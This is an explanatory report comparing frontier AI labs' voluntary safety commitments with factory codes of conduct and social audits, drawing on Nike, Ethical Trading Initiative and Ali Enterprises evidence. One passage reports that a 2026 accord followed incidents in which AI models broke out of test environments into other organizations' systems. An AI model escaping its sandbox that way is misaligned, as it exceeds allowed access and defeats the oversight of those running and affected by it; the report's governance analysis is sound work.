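# Whether voluntary AI lab safety commitments hold: the evidence from supply chain labor codes

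## What did AI labs promise, and why compare them with factory codes?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Since 2023, the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot contain. Breaking most of these promises carries no legal penalty. The oldest joint set dates only from July 2023, so there is a short record to judge by.

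Clothing, shoe and electronics companies have made similar promises about conditions in their suppliers' factories since the 1990s. The main reason to compare these promises with those of AI labs is that researchers have had time to find out what changed, by visiting the factories or at least examining their inspection records. The promises have much the same structure, even though the workplaces have little in common.

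### How factory codes arose

Factory codes arose because brands came to rely on suppliers to make their goods. Nike is the standard example, and *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) traces how the change happened there. The company began in 1964 as an importer of Japanese running shoes. Co-founder Phil Knight thought that a firm buying from cheaper Japanese factories could undersell Adidas and Reebok, which still made their own shoes in countries like Germany and the United States. Nike later opened its own factories in Maine and New Hampshire but closed them in the early 1980s as costs rose, and by 1982 about 86% of its athletic shoes came from Korea and Taiwan. When costs rose there too, Nike urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s, more than 800 factories in 51 countries made Nike products and employed over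 600,000 people, while Nike itself employed 24,291.

In this arrangement, the brand designs, buys and sells the goods, and a separate firm, the supplier, makes them in its factory. When reports of bad conditions began to appear, Nike's managers first answered that the workers were not Nike's employees, so Nike was not responsible for their treatment.

That answer did not last. During the 1990s the press reported on underpaid workers in Indonesia, child labor in Cambodia and Pakistan, and poor conditions in China and Vietnam. In 1992 Nike wrote a code of conduct, a brand's written rules on wages, hours, safety and rights for the factories that supply it. Every supplier had to sign the code and post it in the factory. The bad press continued. In May 1998 Knight told the National Press Club in Washington that Nike's product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary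 abuse". Starting that year, Nike raised the minimum age to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere, and it made shoe suppliers meet American standards for indoor air.

Somebody then had to check. A social audit is an inspection of a workplace against a code of conduct, by the brand's own staff or by a firm hired for the purpose. By the mid-2000s a Nike supplier could face several kinds:

- Nike's production staff made a general one-day check of labor, safety and environmental conditions, once or twice a year.
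- Nike's compliance specialists made a 48-hour audit, spread over several days and announced in advance, which covered more than 80 items and produced a score out of 100.
- Outside inspectors working under the Fair Labor Association made unannounced visits to a 5% sample of suppliers each year.

Nike kept the 48-hour audit in-house because of trouble with hired auditors in the late 1990s, including a scandal over the accounting firm Ernst & Young's audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam. Critics of hired auditing worried that auditors have a reason to be lenient if they want another contract, since brands and suppliers pay for the inspections. In-house auditing also had critics, who worried that brands and suppliers might both prefer to hide violations.

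The Fair Labor Association was one attempt at a way out. It is a multi-stakeholder initiative (MSI), a standard-setting body that companies and civil society groups govern jointly, sometimes with governments; in this case companies, universities and non-governmental organizations sit together. Bodies like it certify auditors and so lend them some credibility. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017) is a survey of the whole field, well beyond clothing, and its researchers found 45 such initiatives setting standards across borders. More than 80% of them dated from before 2010. They shared a basic design of formal decision-making, standards that every member must follow, and some form of external audit. Only 14% of those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body gave a seat to the people whom the members' operations affect, such as workers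 or local communities. (The researchers worked from what the initiatives published about themselves, so these figures describe rules on paper.)

Codes also multiplied. Locke and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate of more than 1,000 corporate codes by 2003, and a factory that sewed for several brands had to satisfy several codes at once. The codes were meant to help where governments in producing countries could not enforce their own labor laws, as many could not. Inspectors would gather information about factories, which consumers could use to press the brands and the brands could use to press their suppliers. At Nike, however, Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results.

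### What the labs promised

The AI promises came faster, and governments had a hand in them from the start. There are four sets to know about.

- **July 2023, the White House commitments.** Seven companies, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to probe their models for dangers, protect them from theft, share safety information and develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
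- **May 2024, the Seoul commitments.** Sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to set limits on severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model that they cannot keep within those limits.
- **By February 2025, the labs' own safety frameworks.** Each Seoul signatory undertook to publish, in time for a follow-up summit in Paris, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
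- **September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Six companies agreed to put their most advanced models under internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The labs' broad 2023 commitments centered on red-teaming (having people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do) and on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). But Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, that the companies promised to look for dangers without saying how the results would affect the decision to release a model. A lab could therefore keep its promise to red-team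 a model and still release the model after finding something alarming.

The Seoul commitments partly closed that gap. Under a Seoul-style safety framework, a company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It then assesses its models before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close they are to a threshold. It describes how it would reduce the risk, such as by changing the model's behavior or tightening security around the weights. If the risk still meets or exceeds the threshold after those measures, the company does not go ahead with the model. For example, a lab might set a threshold at a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit to particular safeguards before releasing such a model. By February 2025, the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai had also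 joined, MLex (2025) reported.

The accord of September 2026 followed a run of incidents in which models broke out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI, and they agreed, among other things, to prevent such behavior. The accord had no dates at first, but the White House announced some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out in full, with SpaceX now listed for Musk's side. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

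### What the two kinds of promise have in common

With both factory codes and AI commitments, the company writes most or all of the rule. Nike wrote its own code. The Seoul signatories share a common text, but each company chooses its own risk threshold, which is the part that matters most in practice. According to the law firm Freshfields, a framework would outline the point at which the company itself deems a risk "intolerable". Home governments contribute "as appropriate". A company may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Under the accord, the companies are also to meet among themselves to work out standards and best practices.

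Brands write labor codes for other firms' factories, while AI labs write safety commitments for themselves, so a lab is both brand and supplier. That might make compliance easier, because the lab doesn't have to control a distant contractor through purchase orders. It also means that the firm writing the rule bears the burden of following it.

Outsiders see little of either industry. The Fair Labor Association published its inspection reports but withheld the names of the factories. Locke and colleagues had Nike's own audit scores because Nike chose to share them. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They are still supposed to share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their governments, but that does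 not help the public much, and governments have withheld information too. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its own framework for vetting frontier models before their release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

Labs have a reason for some of this secrecy that shoe factories never had. A full account of how a model can help with a cyberattack may be useful to an attacker, while a report about blocked fire exits carries no such risk. The commercial exception is more familiar.

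The penalty for breaking the promise is mainly reputational. A supplier with a bad audit grade risked losing orders, because Nike passed the grades to the managers who placed them, while the brand that wrote the code risked mostly bad press. Joining a multi-stakeholder initiative (MSI) did not always expose a brand to stronger penalties. One in five of the initiatives that MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center surveyed had no power to suspend, expel or otherwise sanction a member. The 2026 AI accord created no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories allowed that laws or regulations might come later. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

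If a brand hides its audit results or a lab hides its test results, customers, journalists and investors cannot punish breaches they never hear about. Secrecy therefore does more damage when enforcement depends on reputation than it would under a law with inspectors who can demand the files.

Factory codes and AI commitments have also prompted the same debate over whether voluntary promises help or hinder government regulation. Critics of factory codes argued that private monitoring crowds out government inspectors and unions, and that it exists to protect brands from lawsuits and bad publicity. Defenders replied that it fills in for states that lack the capacity to inspect, and may even strengthen them. When the Biden administration secured the 2023 commitments, it called them "an important first step" in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and said it would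 also pursue legislation. Ee and O'Brien were unsure at the time whether the commitments would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

### What it means for a commitment to hold

People who argue about whether a company's promise "holds" are often arguing about different things. There are three, and a commitment holds in the full sense only if all of them are true:

1. The firm does what it said it would do.
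2. The promise survives when keeping it becomes costly.
3. The firm's conduct reduces the harm that prompted the promise.

Whether a company did what it said is the easiest thing to check, at least when the promise is specific. A company that promises to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 either does so or doesn't. A promise to "aim" to hold a meeting is harder to break, so keeping it shows less about the company.

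Showing that a firm will keep a promise when doing so hurts its business takes a different sort of evidence, because a promise that is easy to keep looks the same whether or not the firm takes it seriously. For a brand, the test might come when a popular shoe sells out and the supplier can fill the new order only by running illegal overtime. For a lab, it might come when a rival is about to release a stronger model and the safety framework requires a delay. Labs can also revise their frameworks. If a lab loosens a threshold a month before its next model would cross it, and publishes its reasons, it has done exactly what the Seoul commitments allow, and in that sense it has kept its word. But it has also abandoned the promise the public was relying on the first time that promise would have constrained it.

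A firm can comply perfectly with a code without reducing harm. Suppliers told Locke and colleagues that some codes came with guides specifying exactly where fire extinguishers should go. Different brands wanted different positions, so factories moved the extinguishers depending on whose auditor was due. The factories complied on the day of the visit, but moving the extinguishers probably made no worker safer. A lab could likewise hire its auditor on time, give the auditor little to look at, and meet the deadline without making any model less dangerous. To find out whether harm has fallen, somebody has to measure the harm itself (injuries and unpaid wages in a factory, break-ins and misuse in the case of AI) and compare it with what would have happened without the promise, which an audit certificate does not do.

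## Did codes of conduct improve working conditions?

Codes of conduct made many factories safer and shortened working hours in a fair number. They did much less about pay, and almost nothing for workers who wanted a union. The evidence is thin given how long the codes have existed, and much of it comes from the brands' own records or from a few dozen workplaces. The two most detailed studies, one on Nike and one on companies in Britain's Ethical Trading Initiative, did not compare factories under a code with similar factories that had none.

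### What Nike's own records show

Nike shared records with Locke and colleagues that contain two separate measures of how its suppliers treated their workers.

The more detailed measure was the score from the 48-hour audit, which Nike introduced in the summer of 2002. Each item, such as hiring, pay or communication between workers and managers, had a fixed weight in the total. The cruder measure was a letter grade from A to D, which Nike's local compliance managers had been giving factories since June 2001. They based the grade on everything Nike knew about the factory, including the audits, the Fair Labor Association's inspections and visits by Nike's staff. Nike's managers used the grades more than the scores when deciding where to place orders, because the grades were easier to understand.

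Judging by Nike's audit scores, conditions improved. The 575 factories Nike had audited at least once averaged 65% on their first audit, and the 117 it had audited again averaged 70% on their second. Locke and colleagues checked whether Nike had returned to its better factories. The 117 had averaged 64% on their first audit, close to the average for all 575, so the same factories gained about six points. Nike tended to revisit its closest partners, which usually scored well, but also factories in countries with weak legal systems, which usually scored badly. Only five factories had a third audit, too few to draw conclusions from their 82% average.

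Judging by the grades Nike's own staff gave them, most of its supplier factories did not improve. Locke and colleagues could compare the first and most recent grades of 763 factories. The grade was the same in 323 of them (42%), lower in 275 (36%) and higher in 165 (22%). Most of the declines were by a single grade, but 94 factories dropped two or three.

Both findings could be right if the audit and the grade measure different things. The audit relies heavily on documents and company records, while the grade is closer to a local manager's opinion of how seriously the factory takes its workers. A factory that starts keeping proper time sheets would gain points on the audit even if its supervisors shouted at people as much as before.

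Another possibility is that factories learned to game the audits. Compliance managers in the field and at Nike's headquarters suggested to the researchers that suppliers were getting better at preparing their documents, and perhaps at coaching workers on what to tell an auditor. On this account, the local staff were not fooled and based their grades on what they saw on the factory floor.

This account comes partly from the people who gave the grades. Some factories may also have lost a grade without getting any worse, if local managers became stricter along with Nike. The company became more demanding over these years, and in 2004 it turned down 43% of would-be suppliers at its first approval check. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and more than one may be true.

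Even on the more favorable measure, the gain was small. Factories improved by six points between audits, about a third of the 19-point gap between average first scores in the Americas (77%) and South Asia (58%). The country a factory was in seems to have mattered more than another Nike audit.

Locke and colleagues examined why location mattered, using an index that scores countries from 0 to 100 on the rule of law (roughly, how far people trust and follow the laws, and how well the courts work). The index alone explained 9% of the variation in first audit scores, and each additional ten points on it was associated with about two more points on the audit. Consistent with this, Toffel, Short and Ouellet concluded that codes are most effective in countries that have made binding legal commitments to protect workers and that have a free press and many active non-governmental organizations.

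These findings count against the defenders' argument that codes fill in for weak states. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, garment and electronics factories in countries from Vietnam to Honduras are more likely to get a visit from a private auditor than from a government inspector. But codes appear to work best where the state already protects workers. A defender could fairly answer that a small improvement is worth more where workers have no other protection.

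The Nike data also show no sign that being a factory's main customer was enough for a brand to make the factory comply with its code. Factories that devoted more of their capacity to Nike had lower first scores, as did factories that had supplied Nike for longer. Once the researchers allowed for region, the link with capacity weakened and the link with time disappeared. Locke and colleagues suggest that inspections by several brands may reinforce one another, and that newer suppliers had to pass a stricter entry check.

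Locke and colleagues kept their conclusion about monitoring on its own when they published the study in the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review* in 2007. But conditions seem to have improved considerably where suppliers also got help with scheduling, quality and efficiency.

Nike's own staff produced most of the data, which might bias it in the company's favor, though the results are still not very flattering. Every factory in the sample was also under Nike's code, so there is no comparison group. If factories in these countries were improving anyway, some of the six points had nothing to do with Nike. If pressure on prices was making factories worse, the code may have achieved more than the figures suggest by slowing the decline.

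### Whether Nike was typical

Other brands and the leaders of the main multi-stakeholder initiatives told Locke and colleagues that Nike's experience was not unique. In *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020) start from growing evidence that private regulation, the academic term for codes and their audits, has not produced lasting improvements for workers. They call the underlying problem decoupling, meaning that companies adopt the practices but the intended outcomes don't follow.

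The case study in *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* covered Chinese factories that supplied two brands, a global clothing company and a global retailer of home products. According to Harvard Business School's summary, factories with better audit scores did not comply better on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security contributions. Neither did factories that sold more of their output to the brand or had supplied it for longer. Supplier traits, such as foreign ownership or a more remote location, seem to have mattered more.

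The result on buying power matches Nike's fairly well, but the result on ownership doesn't, since foreign-owned and locally owned factories did about equally well on Nike's audit. The result on audit scores is more troubling. If a good score is weak evidence that a factory pays its workers properly, then a rise from 64% to 70% may be weak evidence that conditions improved. However, these results cover only the suppliers of two brands in a single country. Wages and hours are also among the easier things for a factory to misreport, so scores might be a better guide to something like fire safety.

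Kuruvilla took on the larger question in a 2021 book, *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, which has chapters on wages and on unions as well as on compliance in general. He identifies three obstacles to improvement:

- **Behavioral invisibility.** A brand can't readily observe how a supplier behaves, and the data that suppliers provide may be unreliable.
- **Practice multiplicity.** Brands and suppliers put private regulation into practice in many different ways, so a factory may face several programs that have little in common.
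- **Causal complexity.** So many things affect working conditions that it is hard to tell which practice, if any, made the difference.

A reviewer for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics called the result a "sobering picture" and thought the whole industry would have to change its practices, but doubted it could without proper incentives for the brands. Working conditions have many interacting causes, which is as much a problem for researchers as for brands. This is partly why, after so many audits, it is still debatable how much codes have done.

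### What workers and managers reported

Scores and grades leave out what workers themselves noticed. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) reports on a project that asked them. The Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI) is an alliance of companies, trade unions and non-governmental organizations whose member companies promise to apply a shared code of nine principles to some or all of their suppliers. By the time of the study, their codes covered at least 20,000 suppliers. After the code had been in use for five years, the ETI commissioned the Institute of Development Studies, a research institute at the University of Sussex, to find out whether workers were any better off.

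The Institute of Development Studies' *Report on the ETI Impact Assessment 2006* (2006) gives the full results from 25 worksites: clothing factories in India, clothing and shoe factories in Vietnam, fruit farms and packhouses in South Africa, banana farms in Costa Rica, and fruit and vegetable suppliers in Britain. The researchers interviewed 418 workers, as well as managers, union representatives and local experts. At each site they asked first what had changed since the code was introduced, then what had caused the change, and finally whether it was good or bad. They counted a change only if the code seemed to be at least part of the cause.

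| Change in which codes played a part | Worksites, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Better health and safety | 20 |
| Shorter regular or overtime hours | 16 |
| Minimum wage paid to certain workers | 9 |
| More regular employment | 8 |
| Less discrimination | 5 |
| Some help to union activity | 5 |
| More union members, or a new collective agreement | 0 |

Codes did best on safety. Managers described better fire precautions, guards on machines, protective equipment, safer handling of chemicals, better lighting, cleaner toilets and proper drinking water. Workers at most sites confirmed the improvements, and they reported fewer accidents and better health. A banana worker in Costa Rica, where the company now insisted on protective equipment, told the researchers, "You almost don't see sickness now."

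The results on hours were more mixed than the count suggests. Workers with young children tended to welcome a shorter week, while migrants without children often wanted all the hours they could get, because a shorter week meant less money. A high enough wage would have made up for the lost hours, but codes had almost no effect on whether workers earned enough to live on. At best, they encouraged factories to pay the legal minimum to people who had been getting less, mainly seasonal and contract workers.

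Codes had little to change on child labor either. All but one of the suppliers said that they employed children under 15 only during school holidays or after school, if at all, and gave the law as the reason. But all three Costa Rican farms and two Vietnamese factories stopped hiring 16- and 17-year-olds because the code restricted their working conditions. Many workers and managers thought this was a change for the worse, because these teenagers had nothing else to do and their families needed the income.

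### Visible results and rights

Codes did far more for things an inspector can see or count, such as fire exits and time sheets, than for rights, which cover what workers may do and how managers must treat them. The items at the top of the table are mostly of the first kind, and those at the bottom are mostly rights.

None of the 25 sites gained union members or signed a collective agreement (a contract between an employer and a union on pay and conditions) because of a code. Codes helped union activity at five sites, but the evidence from these is weak. Two were in Vietnam, where independent unions were illegal. The representatives there who said they had become more active belonged to the official, party-controlled union. The other three were the Costa Rican banana farms. Managers there now told new workers that they were free to join a union, but the company had formally recognized that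 right only after an international campaign by unions and non-governmental organizations. Some supervisors still warned workers against joining, and some workers believed they could still lose their jobs for it.

Some factories set up workers' committees instead. All six Indian factories had one, and four said that codes were the reason. Workers at only one factory said that the committee had improved communication with managers. In Costa Rica, similar committees seemed to make it harder for unions to organize, and workers did not understand the difference between a committee and a union.

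Most of the progress on discrimination was also modest. One South African farm wrote an equal opportunities policy, and a Vietnamese factory dropped age limits from its job advertisements. The Costa Rican farms had begun offering women chances of promotion, but all their supervisors and managers were still men. The study did not find that codes had changed underlying habits, such as reserving better-paid tasks for men.

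*Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (2012) attributes the gap to companies' interests. A company that helps design a monitoring program will tend to favor minimal standards, such as requiring fire doors, because meeting them wins it legitimacy and protects it from journalists and activists. It will tend to neglect the rights to organize, bargain and strike, because workers who can do these things weaken the company's control over its supply chain, for example by stopping a shipment.

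Another possible explanation is that codes can't do much about unions, even when the brand is willing. No code could create an independent union in Vietnam. In India, union officials said that workers came and went too quickly to organize, and the law did not oblige employers to recognize a union. But codes also had no effect on unions at the sites studied in South Africa and Britain, where the law favored workers. This is some evidence that the companies weren't really trying, though two sites in each country already had a union, which left less room for improvement.

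The visible results are somewhat suspect too. At two of the Vietnamese factories, protective glasses and drinking cups appeared only when buyers or auditors visited. In India, a group of contract workers interviewed away from the factory said the medical boxes were emptied after the visitors left. One South African farm passed an outside audit with only minor safety findings, although its contract workers had no written contracts and the contractor verbally abused them.

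Permanent staff gained the most from codes nearly everywhere, while migrant and contract workers saw less change or had poorer terms to begin with. Some managers in India and Vietnam left contract workers out of their written records and mentioned them only in conversation. There was anecdotal evidence that suppliers under pressure to cut their regular workers' overtime were bringing in contract workers instead. If that was at all common, a factory could have reduced its recorded overtime by moving the work to people the code barely reached.

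Britain was the main exception. Under pressure from buyers, all four British suppliers cut the number of labor contractors they used, and three of them hired more workers directly. Two foreign workers said that, while working for a contractor, they had each paid an agency £1,000 to arrange the job, shared a five-bedroom house with 14 other people, and taken home about £60 a week. When they asked to leave and find their own housing and work, the contractor threatened them. They said that as direct, permanent employees they lived "like normal English people". Most of the British workforce remained temporary, but for workers in that position, a change of employer is a much bigger improvement than a slightly higher audit score.

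The researchers did not claim that the 25 sites they studied were typical. Some companies were slow to hand over full lists of their suppliers, and several suppliers declined to take part, so the sample probably leans toward the better ones. This bias probably means that 20 out of 25 overstates the safety gains across all 20,000. But it makes the finding on unions more convincing, since even suppliers that were willing to let researchers in had no new union members. The researchers also had to rely on people's memories to decide what had caused each change, and many of those people had never heard of the Ethical Trading Initiative.

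### What the multi-stakeholder initiatives can show

The Ethical Trading Initiative paid for a study of its own effects, which is unusual for a multi-stakeholder initiative. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) draws on a decade of research into these initiatives and covers 40 of them, including the Ethical Trading Initiative and the Fair Labor Association. Only 5 of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect in the previous five years on the people they were meant to protect. Most of the 20 either claimed broad benefits without evidence or had no public information about their effects. MSI Integrity also found that initiatives often presented measures of their size, such as the number of factories audited, as results.

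The rules of these initiatives were not encouraging either. As in the 2017 survey of the field, few initiatives (13%) included affected people on their governing bodies, and none gave them a majority. Most required no unannounced audits or spot checks. Almost a third had no complaint procedure for workers or communities. Of the 27 that had one, only seven disclosed the outcomes of individual complaints, and only three required asking the injured party what the remedy should be.

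The standards were often weak. Of the eight prominent supply-chain initiatives that MSI Integrity examined closely, more than half mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required its members to pay a living wage by a fixed date. A company could follow every rule of an initiative with such weak standards and leave its workers about as poor as before. Only two of the eight recognized that brands have a responsibility to buy responsibly, although low prices and short deadlines help drive abuses.

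MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed as a means of protecting human rights. It acknowledged that initiatives can achieve good results when their corporate members genuinely want to change, but argued that they can do very little when that goodwill breaks down. This means the initiatives are weakest when keeping a commitment starts to hurt the company.

Bennett Freeman disagreed in a reply on the website of the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity's research had begun. Freeman is not neutral, since he led the talks that produced one such initiative, co-founded another and sat on the early boards of two more, but he knows what the founders intended. He wrote that they meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and expected law to follow where possible. He therefore thought it was too early to dismiss the initiatives. He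 acknowledged their faults, including the absence of trade unions from the Fair Labor Association's board, and accepted that any direct effect is hard to show, particularly when success means that an abuse never took place.

Some evidence suggests that initiatives spread norms. At least 16 of the 23 national plans that governments had published on business and human rights mentioned such initiatives. In the Ethical Trading Initiative study, five of the six Vietnamese suppliers said that codes had made them more aware of their country's law or better at complying with it. One Indian manager said that better compliance had also cut the cost of bribing labor inspectors. This evidence doesn't show whether the initiatives led governments to pass laws sooner than they otherwise would have.

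MSI Integrity and Freeman disagree less than they seem to. MSI Integrity agreed that initiatives can help to build norms, trust and knowledge, and Freeman agreed that governments must do more. They mainly disagree about whether an initiative makes regulation more or less likely. MSI Integrity worries that a label reassures people who would otherwise demand a law. More than three-quarters of the initiatives in its database used a word like "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their name or mission, and few shoppers or officials have time to find out how little such a word might cover. Freeman thought initiatives could set minimum standards that stronger rules could build on. Each view probably fits at least one industry.

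Another objection is that a review of procedures can't show what happened to workers. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center gave the same warning about their 2017 survey. An initiative might have the power to expel members but never use it, or have poor rules but conscientious members. If nobody has measured the effect on workers, we don't know whether there was one.

For evidence of outcomes, the 2020 review had to rely on academics and other outside researchers, who had found sparse, limited and often local benefits, if any. Most of this research covered farming and forestry, and its results were mixed. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the initiatives lack the means to detect and correct abuses, but only weak evidence on whether, or how much, they have helped factory workers. Nearly three decades after the first initiative appeared, most of the oldest ones had no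 recent measurements of their own that could challenge the review's findings.

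## Why did factories pass audits and stay unsafe?

On September 11, 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labor standard that covers health and safety.

Many of those who died could not get out. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, which draws on a federal report, the building had no fire alarms and had grids over the windows. The two exits on the second floor were always locked. An illegal wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. An inspector who could walk freely around the building ought to have noticed most of these faults.

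### Who certified Ali Enterprises, and what followed

Four organizations had a part in certifying Ali Enterprises. Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit, wrote the SA8000 standard. It got much of its money from corporations, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. A related body accredited the firms that could issue certificates. One of those firms, the Italian company RINA, certified the factory without visiting it. RINA had subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, an unaccredited company that, according to Clean Clothes Campaign, had a reputation for approving an unusually high share of factories in Pakistan. RI&CA audited the factory in June and July 2012, and RINA issued the certificate on August 20.

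Clean Clothes Campaign records that RINA was hired, but not by whom. The factory may well have paid, because factories sometimes seek and pay for their own audits when they want an SA8000 certificate (Short, Toffel and Hugill, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016).

The auditors checked fire safety and recorded plenty of fire extinguishers, clear passageways, and exits that stayed unlocked while people were inside, according to the excerpts of their report in Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*. But in *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA*, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the families, describes locked doors, blocked routes, and a single available extinguisher that did not work.

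RINA (2018) maintained that the factory met the standard when the auditors visited and had stopped meeting it by the time of the fire, about two months later. There is good reason to doubt this. Abdulrauf Shaikh, a longtime inspector, examined the factory in 2010, in 2011 and again in July 2012, and found a locked fire exit every time, according to Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*. He recalled the owners telling him, "We are SA8000-certified. Whether you pass us or fail us, that's your issue." (Unless that conversation took place after his last visit, they were claiming the certificate before RINA had issued it.)

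But if RINA is right, the certificate was out of date within three weeks after it was issued, and a buyer relying on it had no way of knowing. RINA has declined to release the audit report, citing legal reasons.

The cause of the fire remains uncertain. Pakistani prosecutors treated it as arson, and in 2020 an anti-terrorism court sentenced two men to death after finding that they had set it because the factory's owners had not paid extortion money (RFE/RL, 2020). The Supreme Court acquitted both men in June 2026 (*Top court acquits two MQM workers*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The judges held that the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, and observed that investigators had no evidence of chemicals being used to start the fire (Abbasi, *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death*). This uncertainty hardly matters for judging the audit, because people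 need a way out of a burning building whether the fire is arson or an accident.

Italian authorities looked into the auditors' part in the disaster. The families' association submitted a report on RINA to the state prosecutor in 2014, and he opened a criminal investigation, which had its last hearing in September 2018, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. That month, the association and several campaign groups filed a complaint under the guidelines for multinational companies set by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Each member government has an office that hears such complaints and can offer mediation. The complainants signed the settlement reached through mediation, but RINA refused, according to the OECD. The settlement would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its auditing, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.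 In December 2020 the Italian office recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the families, without implying liability. RINA (2021) replied that it would carry out the recommendations as far as possible.

Most of the compensation came from KiK, a German discount retailer that campaigners say bought about 90% of the factory's output. KiK contributed $5.9 million in total but agreed to most of it only in 2016, after a public campaign, a lawsuit in Germany by four survivors and relatives, and mediation by the International Labour Organization. RINA and the two bodies behind the SA8000 standard had paid nothing when Clean Clothes Campaign compiled its chronology. An auditing firm that wrongly passes a factory may lose some reputation but seems to risk little else.

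### How an unsafe factory passes

Ali Enterprises was an extreme case, but unsafe factories can pass audits for fairly ordinary reasons, and several of those reasons probably applied there.

The best-studied reason is **audit capture**, in which an auditor's findings shift to favor whoever chooses, pays or gives access to the auditor. The same worry applies to the outside evaluators of AI labs. Capture can happen without a bribe, since a supplier that hires its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. An auditor who has visited a factory several times may also grow lenient by coming to see things as its managers do, or may keep checking the problems from last time and miss new ones.

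When the brand hires the auditor, the supplier loses its hold over them, but the brand may still want good news because it has its own reputation to protect, as Nike did when Ernst & Young audited its Vietnamese supplier in 1997. KiK's statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* suggests this motive. KiK said that an independent third party had audited and re-audited Ali Enterprises four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". Shaikh, who did find the locked exit, was working for a European company that was still deciding whether to use the factory. A company at that stage has less to lose from a bad audit than one whose jeans are already being sewn there, because it can take its orders elsewhere.

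Suppliers can also prepare for audits. Brands usually announce them, often weeks ahead, so factories have time to unlock doors, clear aisles and hand out protective equipment. If a factory locks the doors again afterwards, the result is **compliance theater**, visible activity that satisfies a checklist without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. RINA's defense, that conditions at the time of the fire differed substantially from those at the audit, is at least consistent with this.

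Pay and hours are harder to stage for a day but easy to misreport. An auditor can't see last month's overtime by walking around a factory, so they have to rely on records and on what workers say. A factory can keep one set of time sheets for payroll and another to show auditors. The auditing firm that Short and colleagues studied ran courses on detecting payroll manipulation, so the problem was evidently common enough to justify training.

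Audits still miss violations. *Silenced* (2026), a report by the British campaign group Labour Behind the Label, draws on interviews with auditors and 255 workers at eight Pakistani garment factories. Nearly two-thirds of the workers were earning less than the legal minimum for their skill level and overtime, while the audits showed nothing wrong. Eight factories can't represent the whole country, but the gap between audit results and actual conditions resembles the one researchers found at Chinese suppliers.

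Some workers do not appear in the records. Police investigators estimated that 1,293 people were in the Ali Enterprises building when the fire started, but only 268 of the factory's workers were registered with the provincial social security institution. An auditor who chose interviewees from those registrations would have missed most of the workforce.

Auditors interview workers to find problems that don't appear in the paperwork, but managers can coach the workers on what to say. Survivors of the Karachi fire recalled having to lie to auditors about their conditions or lose their jobs. The workers whom Labour Behind the Label interviewed in 2026 were also afraid to speak out. A worker who tells an auditor the truth takes an immediate personal risk for an improvement that may never come. If the audit goes badly enough, the brand may move its orders elsewhere, and the worker may lose their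 job anyway.

A supplier with more orders than it can finish may also pass some of them to a smaller workshop that no auditor visits. The main factory then records less overtime, and nobody reports on conditions at the workshop. It is hard to say how common this is, partly because audit databases include only audited sites.

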